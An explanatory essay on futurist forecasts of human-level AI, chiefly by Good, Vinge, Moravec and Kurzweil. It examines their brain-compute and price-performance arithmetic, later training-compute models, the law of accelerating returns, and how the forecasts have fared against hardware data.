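# Futurist forecasters of AI timelines: their methods, track record and influence

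## The forecasters and the dates they gave

Since the 1960s, a few scientists, engineers and writers have published dates by which they expected machines to match or surpass human intelligence. The best known is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who works at Google. He has said since 1999 that computers will reach the human level by 2029, and since 2005 that a "singularity" will come around 2045. Readers have reason to ask how seriously to take such dates, since a forecaster's fame is not evidence that he can predict events thirty years ahead.

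*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organization RAND, reports that expert forecasts have moved from mid-century towards the near term over the past five years. Some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, now speak of AGI in one to four years. Kurzweil settled on 2029 long before such dates were common.

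### What the dates refer to

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and the date means little unless that level is defined. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but forecasters define it differently. Sarma and colleagues count a system as AGI when it can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, across a wide range of fields. They also cite a large survey of AI researchers that asked about two other milestones. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. It was 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to use.

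A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine intelligence changes the world too fast or too deeply for anyone to foresee what follows. The word is older than the theory, and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann, one of the designers of the modern computer, speaking of accelerating technology and an approaching "singularity" in human history. An intelligence explosion is one mechanism that might produce such a point, in which AI improves AI and each round of improvement speeds up the next.

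Most of the forecasters also rely on exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Kurzweil likes to explain it by counting steps, as he did in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009). Thirty steps of one reach 30, while thirty doublings reach about a billion. The first ten doublings reach only 1,024 and the first twenty about a million, so nearly all of the growth comes at the end. Kurzweil argues that human intuition is linear, so even scientists underestimate where computing will be in twenty years.

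### Good, Vinge and Moravec

Irving John Good was a British statistician who worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design even better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell its makers how to control it. Later quotations sometimes omit that condition.

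Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces Good's version of the idea back to 1959 and quotes Turing in 1951 expecting thinking machines to outstrip human powers before long. In 1965 Good added a date. He wrote, in conclusions he introduced as mainly his own opinions, that it was "more probable than not that, within the twentieth century," someone would build the machine.

Good (1962) had earlier been bolder, giving a single year, 1978, "for what it is worth" in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought that engineers who had managed to give a machine a small lizard's mental potential could probably match a human baby's by spending far more, and that a slightly bigger budget would get them a baby Newton. They could then educate it and ask it to design its successor. Good admitted that machines might instead hit a ceiling and be merely very useful for retrieving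 information, translating, and writing uninspired poetry, but he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed.

Both dates have passed. No machine at the end of 2000 came close to meeting Good's definition, so the 1965 forecast failed. It is harder to say how badly it failed, because "more probable than not" could mean 51% or 95%, and a miss counts far more against a forecaster who meant 95%. His guesses about design have proved more accurate than his guesses about timing, which were decades out. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use a very large artificial neural network, to learn through positive and negative reinforcement, and to be good with language. He also thought that tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons.

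Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, gave the singularity its modern meaning. By his own account in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (Vinge, 2005), he had been promoting the scenario since a 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni*. The version people quote is his paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which opened by predicting that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making that prediction for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates later in the paper: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

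The "event" is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and Vinge allowed four routes to it. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might "wake up" together with their users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. This breadth makes the forecast easier to satisfy and harder to score. For example, Vinge remarked in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test of the time, and a generous judge could use that standard to interpret the third route very broadly.

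If the singularity was not going to happen, Vinge wrote, hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of design. Ten years later he added notes to the essay, which appear in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013). He still thought the range of 2005 to 2030 reasonable, but he now thought the strongest objection was that people might build hardware as powerful as a brain and never manage to organize it into a mind. As of December 2026, that range has four years left. Because "I'll be surprised" gives no probability, nobody can say exactly how wrong Vinge would be if 2030 passed without a singularity.

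Vinge based his confidence largely on the steady growth of computing power, for which he cited Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec projected when affordable computers would reach hardware parity, the point at which a computer performs as many calculations per second as a human brain is thought to. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) put this in the 2020s. Moravec believed that the growth of computing power sets the pace for intelligent machines, so he also treated the hardware date as a rough date for machine intelligence.

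Moravec is unusual in having published a history of his own changes of mind, *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). By his account, he thought in 1974 that the necessary computing power was about ten years off, and by the end of the 1970s that it was about twenty years off. In the mid-1980s he said 2020 or 2030, and in the 1990s about 2030. Over some twenty years of forecasting, his date became about forty-five years later. The first two dates were conditional, though. The one from 1974 assumed spending on the scale of the Apollo moon programme, and the next assumed an effort like that of the weapons laboratories. Neither materialized. But he also twice raised his estimate of how much computing a brain does, and that kind of revision ought to make a reader wary of any single year.

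### Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil, born in New York in 1948, was a successful inventor before he became famous as a forecaster, and much of his standing rests on his inventions. As a teenager he wrote a program that analysed the melodies of composers such as Chopin and Mozart and produced new music in their style. He later said the music sounded like the work of a third-rate student of theirs, but the program got him onto national television in 1965. After studying at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he developed software that could recognize printed letters in any ordinary typeface. He says a conversation with a blind man on a plane gave him the idea of using it in a machine that reads print aloud, which he presented in 1976. The musician Stevie Wonder bought one, and their friendship led to the Kurzweil 250, a synthesizer that imitated a grand piano and other orchestral instruments.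 Kurzweil also built commercial speech-recognition systems. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* criticizes his forecasts but credits him with these achievements, and calls him "famous (or notorious)" for his views on the future.

Kurzweil's inventions show that he understood pattern recognition, then one of the hard problems of AI, from working on it, and that he could judge what engineers might build within a few years. Forecasting the whole field three decades ahead is a different task, on which an inventor gets almost no feedback. Admirers have tended to treat the two as the same skill. In March 1999 The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines* asked how seriously readers should take Kurzweil's predictions, and answered "Very", citing his "proven track record". The same article gave the processing power of the brain as about 20 billion calculations per second. Kurzweil's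 own figure ten years later was about 10 million billion, or 500,000 times as many. It is unclear who made the mistake in the article.

Kurzweil gave his dates in four books, the first of which, *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), does not contain 2029. It bases its forecast on the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal that a machine should count as intelligent if a judge who converses with it by text cannot tell it from a person. In the chapter "Passing the Turing Test", Kurzweil predicted that reports of disputed passes would begin in the first decade of the 2000s and that several decades of argument over method would follow. He expected a pass that no reasonable person familiar with the field would question "sometime between 2020 and 2070". He added that he could offer no assurance of being more accurate than Turing, who had expected success by 2000.

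Nine years later, Kurzweil replaced the fifty-year range with a deadline near its early end. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) predicted that a machine would pass the test by 2029, and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) repeated the prediction. In 2009 he told the Computer History Museum that he had been "very consistent" about 2029, which was true of the previous ten years. His 1990 range is compatible with 2029 but is a much more cautious forecast.

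Kurzweil has been less consistent about what must happen by 2029 than about the year itself. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he says that a valid pass of the Turing test would mean an AI had mastered language and common-sense reasoning as humans possess them. His rules for the test, agreed for a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, are stricter than most. He adds that a machine able to pass would have to hide its strengths, since instant answers to hard mathematics would give it away. He expects that by the time an AI passes, AI will be far beyond the best humans in most fields. This is a higher bar than the definition of AGI that Sarma and colleagues use, because a system could do most paid work and still have an odd gap that a clever questioner would find. In the 2009 interview, however, Kurzweil described the 2029 milestone as having both the hardware and the software to simulate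 human intelligence, with the software coming from detailed models of the brain. An AI that passed the test without such models would fulfil one version of the prediction but not the other.

The second date, 2045, is less closely tied to an observable event. Kurzweil's singularity is a merger in which people connect their brains to computers and most of their thinking becomes non-biological. He says he uses the word as a metaphor and does not expect the pace of change to become infinite. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary of the 2005 book's argument, he rejected the early 2030s because the expansion of intelligence would not yet be profound enough. By the mid-2040s, he calculated, the computing capacity produced each year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. That threshold is a matter of choice, and someone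 who found a millionfold increase profound enough would get an earlier date from the same curve. The 2024 book speaks of people extending their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045, which is a different quantity. The New Republic's *The Prophet*, a review of that book, calls his singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design".

Kurzweil's date of 2045 is also closer to Vinge's forecast than it looks. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity. In that sense, the machines Kurzweil expects by 2029 would already bring it about, just inside Vinge's window. Moravec's last date was also about 2030. These three forecasts fall within a year or so of one another, but they are not independent. All three forecasters extrapolated the growth of computing power, Vinge cited Moravec's curve, and Kurzweil thanked Moravec in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) as one of the expert readers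 who checked the book. If their shared premise about hardware and intelligence is wrong, all three forecasts lose their basis.

### Credibility and influence

A prominent forecaster's influence is easily confused with their credibility. Credibility is whether the forecaster deserves belief, which depends on method and record, while influence is whether other people act on the forecast. The cover of Kurzweil's 2024 book carries endorsements of both. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, writes that few people have done as much to shape how the world thinks about AI, which could be true even if nothing Kurzweil expects for 2029 happens. Peter Diamandis, the founder of the XPRIZE competitions, praises Kurzweil's "accurate projections", a claim that only a count of the predictions can support.

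The same caution applies to Google's decision to hire Kurzweil in 2012, and to the writers who since 2021 have drawn large audiences with detailed scenarios of the next few years. An audience or a job shows that somebody found the forecaster interesting or useful, not that the forecasts were accurate. Good is the clearest example of this difference. His date turned out to be wrong, but Vinge quoted his argument at length, including the forecast, 28 years after he published it.

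A forecast can also persuade people on the day it appears, while the evidence on its accuracy may take decades to come in. Kurzweil joked about this in a column for *The Library Journal*, which Kurzweil (2024) republished. He wrote that one advantage of the futurism business is that by the time readers can find fault with a forecast, it is too late to ask for their money back.

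## Calculating a date for human-level AI from computing power

A forecaster using Kurzweil and Moravec's method first estimates how many calculations a human brain performs per second. The forecaster then plots price-performance, which is how many calculations per second a fixed sum of money buys, and extends the line into the future. The year the line reaches the brain's figure is the date of hardware parity. Finally, the forecaster assumes that software as capable as a person will exist by that year, or a stated number of years later.

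Good tried a rough version of this in 1970. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, reports that he started from an existing estimate of about a trillion neurons in the brain and assumed that electronic components would keep shrinking. He projected a machine about as intelligent as a person for 1993, give or take ten years. This was one of three dates Good gave, all of which have passed.

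### Kurzweil's arithmetic

In 1999 Kurzweil based his estimate on the connections between neurons. He assumed that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons (a one followed by eleven zeros, or a hundred billion), that each has about 10³ connections, and that each connection performs 200 calculations per second:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

That is 20 million billion. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he predicted that $1,000 of computing would match this figure in about twenty years.

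The 200 reflects the time a connection takes to reset after a signal, about five milliseconds, so the calculation treats every connection as always working at top speed. Most neurons fire far less often, which makes the estimate too high. But the estimate also counts each signal as a single calculation, and Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that a detailed simulation of neurons needs about a thousand calculations per signal, which would raise the figure to about 10¹⁹. Nobody knows how far these two errors cancel out.

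By 2005 Kurzweil preferred to estimate the brain's computing power from programs that do the same job as a small part of it, scaling up their needs to the whole brain. Moravec's work on vision led to an estimate of about 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Software by the engineer Lloyd Watts needed about 10¹¹ to locate sounds as well as people do, a job that occupies at least a thousandth of the brain's neurons, so it also implied about 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement, implied 10¹⁵. Kurzweil adopted 10¹⁶ to be cautious and argued that the agreement between these estimates supported the approach. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three cases involve perception or movement. Scaling them up assumes that the parts of the brain that plan, reason and use language need no more computing for their size than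 the parts that detect edges and sounds.

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, bases the price line on a record that starts with the machines that processed the 1890 US census. He describes the growth since then as "doubly exponential", meaning that the doubling time itself gets shorter. His dates depend on such growth continuing, though whether it has to is a separate question.

In 2005 he put a personal computer at a little over 10⁹ calculations per second, and his chart reached 10¹⁶ in 2025. He then brought the date forward to about 2020, arguing that special-purpose chips could handle repetitive calculations a thousand times more cheaply and that idle computers on the internet could supply another factor of a hundred or more. He thought the software would take about a decade longer than the hardware, which leads to his forecast of 2029. The price line has no bearing on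 this ten-year allowance for software.

His calculation for 2045 starts from the same curve. He projected that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. He expected the world to be spending $1 trillion a year on computing by then, enough to buy 10³⁵ calculations per second. Ten billion human brains, at 10¹⁶ each, come to 10²⁶. A year's new machines would therefore have a billion times the computing power of all human brains, and he based the date on that factor. AI Impacts points out that this compares one year's production of machines with the total number of brains, when the natural comparison is between all working machines and all brains. The difference is probably small if computers last only a few years.

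The required speed of growth is a bigger problem. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. Reaching 10²⁶ by 2045 would require price-performance to rise a billionfold in about thirteen years, which is thirty doublings, or one about every five months. If each doubling took a year, the rise would take until the early 2060s, and at 2.5 years per doubling it would take until the next century.

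### Moravec's retina

Moravec used the retina because it is a piece of brain tissue whose job engineers had partly reproduced. Moravec estimated that it makes about a million detections of edges and motion at a time and repeats them ten times a second. His experience with robot vision suggested that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection:

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second

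In 1998, Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS, or 1,000 million instructions per second. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. The same comparison in his 1988 book *Mind Children* had given about 10¹³. Kurzweil's 1999 estimate for the brain was 200 times Moravec's 1998 estimate.

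Moravec used computer chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was as powerful at chess as a general-purpose computer of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Moravec thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would make the two figures consistent. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction, and if his brain estimate had been ten times higher, a three-hundredth would have sounded about as plausible.

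He also had to choose a price for the computer. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. But he did not expect anyone to spend tens of millions of dollars on imitating one person when people are plentiful and cheap. He argued that machines with human abilities would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. This economic judgment puts the date much later than a forecast based on the world's most powerful machine would.

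Moravec concluded that home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030. He wrote that computing power doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. AI researchers in 1998 typically had about 500 MIPS, so reaching 100 million would take a 200,000-fold increase, or between 17 and 18 doublings. Those doublings would be complete in 2016 at the fastest rate, 2024 at the middle rate and 2033 at the slowest.

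### How far an error moves the date

There is a simple rule for how much a wrong brain estimate matters. Suppose price-performance doubles every T years, and the brain really performs k times as many calculations as the forecaster thought. The line then has to climb for another log₂(k) doublings, so parity comes later by:

T × log₂(k) years

For example, a hundredfold error amounts to 6.6 doublings. It moves the date by 6.6 years if a doubling takes one year, and by 16.6 years if a doubling takes 2.5 years.

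Kurzweil used this property to defend his dates. Even if his brain estimate was a thousand times too low, he wrote in 2005, the singularity would come only about eight years later. An underestimate by a factor of a million would delay it by about fifteen years, and a factor of a billion by about twenty-one. Exponential growth does make the method tolerant of bad brain estimates, but his figures assume a doubling time that starts at one year and keeps getting shorter. If the doubling time stayed at 2.5 years, the same three errors would cause delays of 25, 50 and 75 years.

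Estimates of the brain's computing power are uncertain enough to shift the forecast date by decades. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reviewed the evidence in a 2020 report. Estimates that count signals between neurons, as Kurzweil's did, mostly fell between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. Moravec's figure is a little below 10¹⁵ and Kurzweil's a little above it, so neither is eccentric. But going from 10¹⁵ to 10²¹ takes twenty doublings, which is twenty years at Kurzweil's pace and fifty at 2.5 years per doubling.

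An error in the doubling time can shift the date even more, because it applies to every doubling. Going from the 10⁹ calculations per second of a 2005 personal computer to Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ takes about 23 doublings. Personal computers would reach that level in 2028 if each doubling took one year, and in 2063 if each took 2.5 years.

### The $1,000 test

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* gives figures for checking the hardware part of the method. Its timeline predicts that by 2019 a $1,000 computer will roughly match the computing capacity of the human brain, but its chapter on 2019 gives the price as $4,000 and the brain's capacity as 20 million billion calculations per second. Both prices are in 1999 dollars. $1,000 in 1999 was worth about $1,500 in 2019 and nearly $2,000 in 2026.

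Graphics cards, which perform many simple operations at once, offer the best value for this kind of calculation. Their speed depends on numerical precision, which is the number of binary digits, or bits, used for each number. Scientific programs usually need 32 or 64 bits, while AI programs often work well with 16 or fewer. Kurzweil did not specify a precision in his prediction, so it is fair to try several. The table uses the peak speeds that the chip maker Nvidia gives for two of its cards. The GeForce RTX 2080 Ti was on sale in 2019, and the RTX 5090, released in 2025, represents the hardware of 2026.

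| Card and list price | Precision | Operations per second | Compared with Moravec's 10¹⁴ | Compared with Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti, $999 | 32-bit | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 13% | 0.07% |
| RTX 2080 Ti, $999 | 16-bit | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 108% | 0.5% |
| RTX 5090, $1,999 | 32-bit | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 105% | 0.5% |
| RTX 5090, $1,999 | 16-bit | 4.2 × 10¹⁴ | 4 times | 2% |
| RTX 5090, $1,999 | 4-bit | 1.7 × 10¹⁵ | 17 times | 8% |

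Kurzweil's prediction failed by his own figure. In 2019 the hardware fell short by a factor of about 1,500 at 32-bit precision and about 190 at 16-bit. The $4,000 version allows for four cards, but they still fall short by a factor of nearly 50 at 16-bit precision. Even in 2026, with 4-bit numbers, the card delivers a twelfth of what he predicted for 2019. These comparisons also overstate what the money could buy, because programs rarely reach a card's peak speed and the computer needed to run the card costs extra.

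In 2019, $1,000 bought enough computing power, at 16-bit precision, to match Moravec's estimate for the human brain. Moravec had predicted this for the 2020s, so his forecast succeeded. The same result doesn't make Kurzweil's prediction correct, because he specified his own number of calculations.

He missed because performance per dollar grew more slowly than he forecast. Between the two cards, it rose about fivefold at 32-bit precision, after inflation, in a little over six years, doubling about every two years and nine months. If that pace held, the performance available for $1,000 in 1999 money would reach 2 × 10¹⁶ around 2046 at 32-bit precision and around 2035 at 4-bit.

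Kurzweil's forecasts were more accurate for machines whose price didn't matter. In 2005 he predicted that supercomputers would reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second early in the next decade, and Japan's K computer did so in November 2011, at 64-bit precision. By his own cautious estimate, brain-scale hardware has therefore existed for fifteen years, although nobody in 2011 had a program that could make the K computer think like a person.

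### Whether software follows hardware

The K computer illustrates the oldest objection to the method, that a fast computer isn't intelligent without the right program. Kurzweil accepts this. AI Impacts quotes him calling hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and reconstructs his reasons for expecting the software in time. He expected engineers to copy the brain's methods by the late 2020s because brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, databases about the brain were doubling in size at a similar rate, and researchers were quickly turning the data into working models. But the growth of brain data doesn't give a date unless someone also knows how much data is needed. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen disputed Kurzweil's claim that understanding of the brain was growing so fast.

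Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon* describes a scenario in which the obstacle to human-level AI is a missing idea rather than a lack of hardware. That idea might turn up only after the computing power to run a human mind had become cheap and plentiful. The date of hardware parity would then be a poor guide to when human-level AI would arrive, though the arrival could be sudden.

Moravec defended the link between hardware and ability with the history of his own field. From 1960 to 1990, he argued, progress was poor because the computing power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, as budgets shrank and more researchers had to share them. After 1990 the power doubled every year, and programs began to read text, recognize speech and steer vehicles across the country. Programs for reading print also improved with computing power. At 10 MIPS, programmers had to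 describe letter shapes by hand, but above 100 MIPS the programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

In Hanson and Moravec (1998), an exchange about the paper, the economist Robin Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to determine the pace of AI progress. He pointed out that if it was the typical researcher's, a funder could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. This is a good objection to a loosely stated theory. His scenario seems more plausible now, because AI companies have made much of their progress by giving small teams access to enormous computers.

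The rise of deep learning, in which large artificial neural networks learn from examples, is the best evidence for Moravec's view. Shah and colleagues quote his 1998 claim alongside a similar one that the AI researcher Richard Sutton made in 2019. Sutton reviewed chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and concluded that general methods which exploit more computation had eventually beaten methods built on human knowledge of the task. Researchers have since found that language models' error in predicting text falls smoothly as training computation grows, over six orders of magnitude. A critic in 2005 could reasonably have said that nobody knew how to turn extra hardware into extra ability, but that is much harder to say today.

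Still, this record supports Kurzweil's conclusion better than his reasoning. Engineers produced the software by training general-purpose networks on huge amounts of data, rather than by scanning brains and copying them. Better algorithms also contributed a great deal. Shah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is progress that charts of hardware prices don't include.

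Computing power for AI grew faster than the $1,000 line. The same paper estimates that computation for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, doubling about every six months. Much of this came from spending, as the cost of training leading systems rose by a factor of about 2.4 a year between 2016 and 2024. A forecaster who tracked only what $1,000 could buy would have missed most of the growth in computing power. Deep learning supports the general claim that more computation brings more ability, but it does not show that human-level ability appears when a $1,000 computer reaches 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

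### Forecasts based on training computation

Later forecasters have tried to fix this by estimating how much computation it takes to train a system, rather than to run one. A simple version multiplies the brain's speed by the length of a human upbringing. With Kurzweil's 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and a billion seconds, or about 32 years, the total is 2 × 10²⁵ calculations. OpenAI used about that much computation to train GPT-4, released in 2023, but GPT-4 did not match people across most intellectual work. Either the brain performs more calculations per second than Kurzweil thought, or artificial networks learn less from each calculation than children do.

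Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known model of this kind in 2020 to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. She used several biological reference points to estimate how much computation training would require. They ranged from the computation in one human lifetime, about 10²⁴ operations if the brain performs 10¹⁵ per second, to all the computation nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, which she put at about 10⁴¹. She then projected how fast algorithms would improve, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how much a developer would spend on a single training run. The model's output was a probability of transformative AI for each year.

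This improves on a single date because readers can see how confident the forecaster is and can change any assumption they disagree with. However, Sarma and colleagues warn that modest changes to the biological inputs can move the results by decades, and that the model assumes an undemonstrated link between brain-sized computation and general intelligence. They add that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested the model.

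The sensitivity rule applies here too. Between 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ there are about 56 doublings. If each doubling took 2.5 years, the pace of price-performance, that range would mean 140 years of uncertainty. If each took six months, the pace of the largest training runs, it would mean 28 years. As Kurzweil said, an error in the brain estimate shifts the date by fewer years when growth is fast, but this holds only for as long as developers can keep multiplying their budgets.

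Shah and colleagues report that Cotra's median was 2052 in 2020, with a 15% chance by 2036, and 2040 two years later, with a 15% chance by 2030. Tom Davidson extended her approach in 2023 by modelling how AI would speed up AI research, and got a median of 2043. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis that put newer data on algorithms and spending into these models and produced central estimates of around 2030. The shift to earlier dates reflects faster progress than the original models assumed. But because the forecasts moved by about twenty years in five, they are a poor basis for confidence in any particular year, including one that agrees with Kurzweil's.

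The newer models also forecast different milestones. The AI Futures Model, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues updated in December 2025, includes a forecast for AI that at least matches the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is a higher standard than ordinary human-level work, so the dates for it are not directly comparable with Cotra's.

Some forecasters avoid guessing how much computation the brain does by extrapolating from the length of tasks AI can complete. The research group METR measures how long software tasks take a skilled person, then finds the length at which AI agents succeed half the time. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and that it would reach a week by the late 2020s if the longer-run trend continues. The forecaster still has to decide how long a task must be before success counts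 as human-level. Requiring a working year instead of a working week makes the task fifty times longer, which moves the date back by a little over three years at a seven-month doubling time.

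## The claim that technological progress keeps accelerating

Every date in the previous section depends on how fast computing power keeps growing. Kurzweil expects the growth to continue because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He claims that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. If he is right, it makes sense to extend the price trend decades ahead, but the trend could change at any time if the law only summarizes the past.

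### How the law is supposed to work

Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) begins with a feedback loop in which engineers use their best tools to make better ones. His standard example, given in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), is computer design. People designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, but they now design computers on workstations that work out many of the next generation's details. In a second loop, people spend more on improving computers as computers become more useful. Kurzweil argues that the first loop makes growth exponential and that the second makes the growth rate rise.

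Kurzweil accepts that no single method can improve forever. Each follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, climbs steeply and levels off. As a method nears its limit, engineers have more reason to look for a replacement, which then begins its own S-curve. Added together, he argues, the curves give continuing exponential growth.

Kurzweil's main evidence is computing. He divides its history since 1890 into five "paradigms": electromechanical calculators, relay machines, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over. He also plotted 49 machines by how many calculations per second $1,000 bought. The doubling time fell from three years (1910 to 1950) to two years (1950 to 1966)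 and then to one.

Kurzweil has narrowed the law over time. In 2001 he applied it to all technology and even to biological evolution, adding that information technologies offered the most precise measurements. His later statements, including those in his 2024 book, concern information technologies. The narrower law is easier to defend, since cars and airliners are not much faster than they were in 1970. But Kurzweil also expects medicine and manufacturing to become information technologies, so his forecasts are almost as broad as before.

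### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The word "singularity" suggests a quantity that becomes infinite. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, points out that exponential growth never does this. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, compares the exponential function 2ᵗ with the hyperbolic function 1/(1 − t):

| t | 2ᵗ | 1/(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
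| 0.5 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.87 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 2.00 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2 | no finite value |

The hyperbolic function has a mathematical singularity at t = 1, but the exponential function is finite at every date. Kurzweil agrees that growth rates in his theory "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large", so his equations have no mathematical singularity in 2045.

A short calculation shows what separates the two kinds of growth. Let W be the stock of knowledge about building computers, and suppose that it grows at a rate proportional to some power of itself:

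dW/dt = k × Wᵖ

Kurzweil's basic model sets p at 1 in the equation dW/dt = kWᵖ, where W is knowledge. It assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, so W grows exponentially. If k and the starting value are both 1, setting p = 2 gives W = 1/(1 − t), which is Walsh's hyperbola, and setting p = ½ gives W = (1 + t/2)². With p = ½, growth never stops, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

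Better tools help build better tools in all three cases, so the feedback loop alone doesn't establish exponential growth. The argument depends on the value of p, which Kurzweil assumes. He calls the assumption conservative, arguing that separate inventions multiply one another's effects. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted by Econlib (2008), describes two opposing effects on growth. Innovators use up the easy ideas, which slows growth, while a larger economy can explore more ideas at once, which speeds it up. Nobody can tell from first principles which effect will be larger.

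Kurzweil then adds spending that grows exponentially on its own. This does produce the double exponential he claims for computing, but his printed formula contains an algebra mistake and grows as the exponential of t², which is slower. A true double exponential is also finite at every date.

### Choosing the milestones and fitting the curve

Kurzweil's broadest chart plots the time between major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, and the gaps shrink steadily. One objection is that people remember recent events in finer detail, so a list of milestones would cluster near the present even if the pace of change were constant. In 2005 Kurzweil answered by combining fifteen lists, most of them by other people, and showing that they all followed the same pattern.

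Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, had used many of the same lists in a 2002 paper and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He fitted both an exponential and an S-curve, preferred the S-curve, and inferred that the rate of change was about at its peak and would soon decline. The first half of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so this kind of data can't show which is right. Using fifteen lists also doesn't remove the bias towards recent events if all their compilers shared it. The milestones are therefore equally weak evidence for Kurzweil's acceleration and Modis's slowdown.

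The computing chart is better because it counts calculations and dollars. Dan Luu, an engineer who has also scored Kurzweil's predictions and found most of them wrong, still objects to how Kurzweil fits his curves. Luu thinks that for chips, Kurzweil took a series of points from the silicon era, added one much older point, fitted what looks like a cubic, and treated its upward bend as exponential. The old point pulls the curve down in the past, which makes it bend upwards in the future. This criticism applies less to the chart of 49 machines, many of which predate silicon. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist, compiled his own history of computing in 2007 and found that performance had improved by a factor of at least 1.7 trillion since the days of manual calculation. But he also found a sharp break in the trend around the Second World War, whereas Kurzweil's formula has growth speeding up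 gradually throughout the century.

That formula can now be checked against 25 years of later hardware. If C is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, Kurzweil's fit was:

log₁₀ C = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

It implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2026. For 2026 it gives roughly 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The graphics card in the previous section's table delivers about a thousandth of that at 32-bit precision and about a sixty-fifth at 4-bit. Honigmann, reviewing Kurzweil's latest book in *The Spectator*, reports that a dollar bought about 12 million computations per second in 2005 and buys about 48 billion now. That is twelve doublings in two decades, or one every 20 months. Price-performance has grown exponentially, but the doubling time has lengthened since the 1990s, whereas Kurzweil's theory required it to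 shorten.

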